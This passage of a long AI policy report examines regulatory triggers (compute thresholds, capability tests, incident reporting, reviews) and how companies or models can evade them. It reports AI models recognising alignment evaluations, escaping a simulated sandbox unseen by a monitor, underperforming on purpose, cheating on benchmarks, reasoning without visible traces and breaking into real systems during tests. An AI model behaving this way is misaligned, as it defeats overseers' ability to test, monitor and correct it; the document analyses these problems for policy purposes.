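| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |

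Of the 19 gaps, 16 are longer than five years, and the median is nine years. The longest gap was for lead. The EPA took 30 years to revise its 1978 limit, and the new limit was ten times stricter. For much of that time, the law therefore allowed more lead in the air than the agency would have accepted if it had reviewed the limit.

The lead review happened partly because an environmental group in Missouri sued and won a court-ordered timetable. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when the EPA misses a deadline, and similar lawsuits have forced several other reviews. Such a lawsuit is worth bringing because the EPA can change the limit itself, whereas a lawsuit over a late review under SB 53 could at best produce a list of recommendations.

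The EPA's reviews take much more work than checking a compute threshold, because the agency has to assess thousands of health studies and expects industry to challenge the result in court. A fairer lesson for AI is that deadlines tend to slip when there is no penalty for missing them, particularly if the decision is controversial.

### What renewals of surveillance powers changed

American surveillance law has the best-known sunset clauses. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the two that stayed temporary let the government demand business records, and Congress extended it several times with few changes.

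In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, supporters could no longer get it through the Senate unchanged, and it lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection of phone records. The power lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and the Senate couldn't agree on terms.

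The expiry dates before 2013 achieved little because most members of Congress, and nearly all of the public, didn't know how the government was using the power. AI rules with secret conditions could have the same problem. If the Trump administration's classified test for covered models had an expiry date, legislators outside the intelligence committees would have little basis for deciding whether to renew it.

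Lawmakers can use a renewal bill to expand a power as well as to limit it. In April 2024 Congress renewed another surveillance programme, known as Section 702, for two years and widened the range of companies that have to help with it. An amendment to require a warrant before officials searched the collected data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

For safety rules, a closer comparison is the federal programme that required about 3,200 chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it. The Senate tried to pass the bill quickly, which requires every senator's consent, but Rand Paul objected. The Senate could still have held an ordinary vote, but that takes time on a crowded schedule. The programme lapsed within days, and two years later Congress still hadn't restored it. Mandatory AI testing under the Hawley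 and Blumenthal bill could lapse the same way, even with a large majority in favour.

### Reviews that gather their own evidence

A review works well only if the reviewers have good information. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that both commit to revisiting their rules and deliberately produce new knowledge for those reviews. They called this combination planned adaptation and found it uncommon.

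The EPA's limits on fine particles are a good example. When they were introduced in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind them. President Clinton ordered the agency to finish another review before the limits led to new pollution controls, and Congress funded a large research programme. In 2000 an independent institute reanalysed the disputed studies and confirmed their main results. The next review was still late, but in 2006 the EPA tightened the daily limit by almost half, on much firmer evidence.

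AI law has some of the same features. Ziosi and colleagues see the risk assessments and incident reports required by SB 53 as a source of evidence for later rules. But the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Department of Technology reviews the definitions. The office's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, too late for the department's first recommendations. In Europe, the Commission had to rely on a database compiled mostly from news stories, which by its own account is neither complete nor verified. The Commission hopes to have evidence from national regulators for later reviews, now that they can enforce the bans.

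## Which triggers take effect early enough

California's wider definition of an AI incident may not apply until January 2028. How much such a delay matters depends on what a rule could have prevented earlier in a model's life and on how much models improve in the meantime.

### From planning to harm

| Stage | Triggers that can first be met here | What a rule can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planned compute or spending | An unprotected training run; theft of the weights, which don't exist yet |
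| Training | Compute used so far; tests of unfinished versions | Use of a dangerous model inside the company |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model | Release, and further damage from inside the company |
| Release | Duties tied to release; number of users | Continued misuse, if the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Harm | Incidents | The next incident |

An official can act at any stage of a model's development or release, but only after learning that the model exists. Scheduled reviews happen on fixed dates, whatever stage a model has reached, so at a review on 1 March, one model may be half trained and another already on sale.

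Regulators permanently lose some options as time passes. The Commerce Department could withdraw Fable 5 after its release because customers used it through Anthropic's servers, but it could not have withdrawn a model that people had downloaded.

### Models at work before release

Many duties begin when a model is released, although the company may already be using it internally. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026 that compared public models with the ones companies were using internally. At a 50% success rate, the best public models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and internal models could probably manage 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the figures were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones.

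Internal models can also be riskier than public versions of the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Outsiders are less likely to notice problems because no customers can complain and no independent researchers are testing the model. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test.

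The main laws and policies treat internal use differently.

| Rule | What applies to internal use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must assess the risks, including models evading oversight, and send the state summaries, normally every three months | A public report before release; models below 10^26 FLOP |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same, and large developers must register | A public report before release; models with no link to New York |
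| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a covered model's life, and incident reports | A detailed report before the model reaches the market; certainty that unreleased models are covered |
| US voluntary framework | Nothing in the public order | The order ties government access to release |
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports; a threshold for AI that speeds up research | An automatic halt |
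| OpenAI's policy | Security controls for High models during development; safeguards for Critical ones | Full safeguards for High models before release |

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines the word. If a company gives a model to ten engineers on Monday, a hundred by the end of the month and its whole research staff a month later, it could plausibly say that extensive use began on any of those dates.

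The model may also change after the review. A company could assess it in January, then train it further every day and connect it to new tools. By March it might be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The quarterly summary is a further safeguard, but the state doesn't get the underlying test data to check it against.

It is still disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. The Act's rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, which suggests that they don't apply to a model kept in-house. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, says that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines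 "putting into service" to include a provider's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would reach most models doing real work inside a company.

The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could try to claim this exception for a model that only helps its researchers. The argument seems weak if the research produces the next commercial model, but no court has settled it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the Act.

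Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed testing programme has a clearer gap. Developers would have to hand over materials on request even for unreleased models, but the bill's ban would apply only when a developer gives someone outside the company access to a model.

One way to close these gaps is to regulate the start of internal use directly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model and then, for a fixed period, use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply to model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so someone would still have to measure capability.

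### How METR measures progress

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. It rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

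p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

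Plotting the time horizons of leading models against their release dates shows how quickly those horizons double. Metavert reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

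If the trend continues, the growth during any delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Example | Growth at 129 days | Range for 158 to 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's deadline for incident reports | 1.08 times | 1.07 to 1.11 |
| Two months | The time Anthropic took to detect and report the police tip | 1.4 times | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| One year | The interval between SB 53's reviews | 7 times | 5 to 11 |
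| Three years | The age of the EU's 10^25 FLOP figure | 360 times | 120 to 1,500 |

Something close to the three-year figure has already happened, even though the figure looks absurd. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Metavert lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17.4 hours, roughly 300 times as long.

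The 12 days between California's deadline and New York's therefore allow very little growth. Much more can occur while outdated laws are being changed. The formula gives growth of about 18 times from the Hugging Face announcement to January 2028. However, the calculation doesn't cover an attack in progress. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions within hours, so a warning 12 days earlier could be very valuable to the next victim.

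The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far internal models were ahead of released ones in the spring. At the 80 percent level, internal models reached 3 to 4 hours and released models 1.5, a gap of one to one and a half doublings, or about four to six months of progress. The 50 percent figures imply a lead of at least two months. Under either estimate, a rule that starts at release takes effect after the capability already exists internally.

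### How far to trust the measure

The calculation depends heavily on which years METR includes. Its January 2026 analysis found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. A one-year delay would allow less than fourfold growth on the slower trend and about 17-fold growth on the faster one. A three-year delay would allow roughly 50-fold and 5,000-fold growth, so any particular number that far ahead is too uncertain to plan around.

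Progress may also have sped up since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That finding is based on an index of many benchmarks rather than on task lengths. If the doubling time for task lengths also halved, from 129 days to about 65, task lengths would grow about 50 times in a year instead of 7.

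METR's original tasks are also becoming too easy. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set, and only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times. Cheating makes the problem worse, and METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

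The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling the task length doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

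The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. METR's November update gives him some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

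So the growth figures probably overstate how quickly AI is taking over whole research jobs. They are more relevant to hacking, which METR tests directly and where an agent can often check whether it has succeeded. They don't show when a model becomes able to help build a biological weapon. The exact doubling time matters less for comparing delays, because on any of METR's trends, AI capabilities grow far more during a year of waiting for a new law than during a 15-day reporting deadline.

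### Lead times in the cases

| Case | When the trigger was met | When harm became possible | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption, for a typical new model | Up to two weeks before training | First internal use, after two to six months of training | About two to six months |
| ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | Before release, when Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger | Release, for misuse by the public | Positive |
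| Anthropic's research threshold | 10 November 2026, by the company's account | Unclear; METR thought models might have crossed it by mid-July | Perhaps four months shorter than intended |
| California's release report | Release | First internal use | Negative, by the length of internal use |
| June withdrawal of Fable 5 | Three days after release | Release | Minus three days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Never, according to California | During OpenAI's internal test | None |
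| False police tip | Probably never, under any reporting law | July 2026 | None |
| California's review of incident reporting | Report in November 2026; law perhaps in January 2028 | By July 2026 | About minus four months for the report, minus 18 for the law |

Only the compute threshold and Anthropic's own tests clearly took effect before the danger arose. The lead time in Europe is partly theoretical, though, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

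The research threshold can be met on a forecast, so it could have taken effect well in advance. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it, and days later Anthropic said it had. A trigger based on forecasts takes effect early only if the company is willing to act while the forecast is still uncertain.

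### The evidence dilemma

The drawback of early triggers is that the people who set them know less about the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

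The 10^26 FLOP threshold illustrates the first danger, since a temporary figure from 2023 is now fixed in state laws and already misses some frontier models. A trigger based on a forecast could instead take effect too early. If Naam is right, a regulator that relied on extrapolated task lengths might impose heavy duties on research automation years before it arrives.

One option is to keep the early duties light, as Heim and Koessler advise for crude proxies, so that a poorly chosen threshold does little damage. Another is to use Karnofsky's if-then commitments, which make the start of a safeguard depend on the evidence.

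Waiting may not produce clear evidence. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

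This is a strong case for early duties that generate evidence, such as notifying regulators, testing unfinished models and keeping records of internal use. It is a weaker case for early bans or mandatory halts, which are harmful when the forecast is wrong. Even a light duty needs someone able and willing to correct its threshold.

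## Which triggers resist gaming

A trigger that takes effect early still does little good if companies can avoid it. How easily they can avoid it depends on who takes the measurement, who gains from a low reading and who can check the result.

| Trigger | Who measures | Who gains from a low reading | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer | The developer | A cloud company, if the developer rents its chips; an auditor with access to records |
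| Capability test | Usually the developer | The developer | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access |
| Incident | The developer, sometimes the victim | The developer | The victim, if it notices |
| Date | Nobody needs to | Nobody | Everyone |
| Official decision | Officials | The developer, while its rivals gain from a high reading | Courts, if officials give reasons |

The company that measures compute, test results or incidents usually benefits from a low figure. This gives outsiders a reason to check the figure, though it doesn't show that any company has cheated.

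### Getting more from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold. All four also have ordinary uses, mainly saving money.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Does it count toward Europe's 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | New general abilities once it adds about 15 percent to the original compute | Yes |
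| Reusing an older model to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Yes, except the older model's own training |
| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parts | 20 to 76 percent less compute | Probably, for both rounds of training |
| Spending more compute on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | No |

These are rough figures, drawn from experiments that mostly weren't designed to measure savings. The 15 percent comes from a short calculation. In a well-known set of training runs by DeepMind, a model's prediction error varied by about 1 percent by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2 percent fall as the smallest clear improvement. Error in those runs fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2 percent fall requires this much compute, relative to the original:

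0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more, which they rounded up. They wanted regulators to ignore lighter fine-tuning because there is too much of it to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. DeepSeek's R1 would have exceeded their cutoff because about 20 percent of its compute was spent on refinement. California's SB 53 now counts fine-tuning of any size, at least when the same company trained the original model.

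Reuse is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any model whose "teacher" was above the threshold, and dividing the threshold by ten for other reused models, which would lower Europe's to 10^24 FLOP. But a tenfold reduction in compute is near the top of the range for reuse. In one experiment they cite, the best reused models needed 60 percent less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. Dividing by ten would bring in many models well behind the frontier.

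Neither the AI Act's threshold nor California's counts the compute a model uses to produce answers. By the estimates above, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the normal compute per answer might perform like one trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this makes every answer expensive, which would deter a company with millions of customers. The expense would be less likely to deter a company using the model for its own research.

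No public evidence shows that a developer has used any of these techniques to escape a duty. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, but the company was asking for a lower threshold at the time, so avoidance is an unlikely motive. Avoiding a rule can look exactly like saving money, which makes it hard for regulators to detect.

### How far outsiders can verify a total

Hardware records give a better estimate than benchmark scores, but still a rough one. Suppose an inspector knew only that Meta had run its 16,384 chips for 67 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Since chips usually reach 20 to 60 percent of their peak, the real total would be between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25. Even the lower figure is above the European threshold. For a model near the threshold, the inspector would need the training logs and proof that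 the chips had been used only for that model.

A developer can also report a low compute total without lying. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that published figures usually cover only the final main run.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best evidence that companies adapt to thresholds comes from French labour law. A firm with 50 employees must take on several duties that smaller firms don't have, such as setting up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms cluster just below 50 employees. In 2000, roughly 400 manufacturing firms had 49 employees and about 160 had 50. Without the threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases.

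They then fitted an economic model to the distortion and estimated that the rules cost affected firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 0.9 percent if wages could fall freely. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the firms' declarations with social security records and found that under-reporting explained much of the clustering.

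A similar study of AI models would be difficult. Outsiders' compute estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a real cluster just below 10^25, particularly with only a few dozen models to plot. The European Commission wouldn't see the cluster either, because developers have to notify it only about models that cross the threshold.

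Staying under a compute threshold also takes less sacrifice than staying under a headcount threshold. An AI developer that gets the same capability from less compute gives up nothing, whereas a French firm that stays at 49 employees gives up growth, which limits how many firms will do it.

### Tests that understate a model

A company can get a low score on a capability test by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many techniques applied after training, such as better prompting, improve a model by the same amount as using five times the training compute. Some are equivalent to more than 20 times the compute. A test that leaves these techniques out underestimates what a determined user could get the model to do.

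The known examples involve weak evidence rather than proven manipulation. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research, it found that the company's survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since appeared.

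Scoring rules can matter as much as effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could escape from a simulated isolated environment without alerting a monitor. In the environment with the weakest defences, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. But the model refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. If refusals count as failures, the success rate falls to 16 percent:

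0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

Whether a 20 percent threshold is met would depend on whether refusals are excluded. Excluding them is the better way to judge what a model can do, since someone who steals the model might train it not to refuse.

Some thresholds have no number. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. If nobody sets that score beforehand, a company doesn't need to lower a result, because it can decide afterwards that the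 result isn't high enough.

A company can also rewrite the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects leading companies to do this, or find another way around it, whenever a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless. But he also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically hasn't crossed one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as 凤凰网科技 also reported. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

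The finding shows that testers can rarely assume this model behaved as if nobody was testing it. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary work. If the model wondered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of real tasks too, that suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real work.

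The finding also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 escaped a capability threshold. Decisions about these thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so the worry is that a model might fail on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an earlier AISI report, which found that models could sometimes do this when told to. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing it spontaneously.

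Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to measuring behaviour. The company looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice, and found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair because a model that behaves better under observation would make the alignment results look too good.

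Checking for deliberate failure is also getting harder. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion relied partly on an AI system that reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave further confidence. But newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

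A model can fake failure much more easily than success, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. This is a reason to prefer rules like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, which requires safeguards when there is doubt about what a model can do. If a rule requires safeguards only after a clear positive result, the developer can go without them even when it is unclear whether the model held back.

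### The diesel emissions tests

Car makers have already built diesel cars that could recognise an emissions test. American and European regulators measured emissions in laboratories, on a standard driving cycle that manufacturers knew in advance.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and their report came out in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

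In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the emissions controls only during those tests. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and some 11 million worldwide. Volkswagen had sold such cars in America since the 2009 model year, so the deception lasted about six years.

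Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise tests, whereas an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen problem by comparing the test with normal use, and from 2017 the European Union added road tests for new car models. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its real work. This would help with hacking and rule-breaking, which show up in ordinary logs, but much less with biological weapons, because the regulator hopes never to see real use.

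### Incidents that nobody looks for

Companies can avoid an incident trigger by not looking for incidents. Anthropic's experience shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

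Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic began looking back only after the events at OpenAI. A less careful company could have skipped the search, probably without breaking any reporting law. A company that finds an incident can still read the definition narrowly, as California's own officials may have done with the Hugging Face intrusion.

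Companies can't game a trigger set by date through misreporting. If they want a later date, they have to lobby for it, as they did before Europe postponed its high-risk AI rules, and their opponents at least get advance notice of the change.

### Outside auditors

The obvious remedy is to have someone else take or check the measurement. Today the developer largely sets the terms.

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
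|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto the review or remove any part |
| Test of Mythos 5.2 | The model, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the summary |
| Assessment of automated research | Extensive internal data | Could remove non-public information |

Anthropic removed nothing from the first review, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) did the model test unpaid and approved the final text. In the third case, METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. These arrangements seem to have worked reasonably well, but they depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

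Who pays the auditors matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a random half, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

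*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar protections for AI, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It describes four levels of assurance, the top two of which aren't feasible yet. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will therefore rely partly on what developers choose to show.

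### Penalties, whistleblowers and second triggers

Penalties for false statements make misreporting riskier if they are large enough. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and if the state caught one false statement in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. By comparison, Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests. California's law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks, so a developer could argue that the bans don't cover a compute total. The AI Act's fines are much larger and also apply to misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information.

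Employees may be the only people who know that a reported figure is wrong. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but it may not cover engineers who schedule training runs, who are more likely to know how much compute a model used. Extending protection to everyone who handles a reported figure would add little burden for developers.

Using more than one trigger makes a rule harder to avoid if meeting any one of them is enough, but easier to avoid if all are required. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of avoiding each of two triggers, and the chances are independent. It avoids the duty 9 percent of the time if either trigger is enough, and 51 percent of the time if both are required. California's upper tier requires both high compute and high revenue, which spares small companies but lets a developer avoid the tier by staying under either threshold.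 In practice the chances won't be fully independent, since a company that hides its compute may also test its models badly. A compute threshold and a capability test still complement each other fairly well, because training a model more efficiently can keep it under the compute threshold but doesn't lower its test score.

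## How gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken compute thresholds

A compute threshold can fail even if every company reports its training runs honestly, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic efficiency, although better training data also contributes.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

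C = C0 ÷ g^t

C0 is the compute initially required for the capability. A tenfold fall in required compute, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, takes 1 ÷ log10(g) years.

| Yearly fall, g | Time to halve | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 year | 1 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

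Researchers have published estimates near all three rates. The bottom right figure is hard to believe, since a single A100 chip at top speed could perform that many operations in about two and a half weeks, and this is a good reason not to extrapolate the fastest rate over three years. But even the slowest rate is a serious problem for American law. Its 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, and at g = 3 a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with that much compute using less than half of Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

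### How researchers estimate the rate

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's size, amount of training data, publication date and how well it predicted the next word in standard texts. They fitted an equation in which prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and more data, and a later date has the same effect as adding more of both.

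The fit shows how fast this "effective" number of parameters and amount of data grow when the real ones stay the same. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the two growth rates add up:

1 ÷ T = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)

Each T is a doubling time. For example, if better methods doubled the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12, they would double effective compute every 8 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. The common figure of "three times a year" comes from this estimate, which covers only pre-training, the main training run, and leaves out later refinement.

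The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Ho (2026) concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this might cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

A simpler method is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

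Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how soon others can reach an existing capability with less compute. It is the right measure for judging a fixed threshold, which loses its purpose when someone can reach the same capability with less compute than the threshold. It differs from progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from.

The method is very sensitive to individual models, though. Scher's results ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year depending on the score level. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. That is implausibly fast for algorithmic progress, and xAI had probably used a lot of compute for the performance it got.

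A comparison of two models from the same developer is more convincing. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year. But it also wrote much longer answers, so running it used up some of the compute saved in training.

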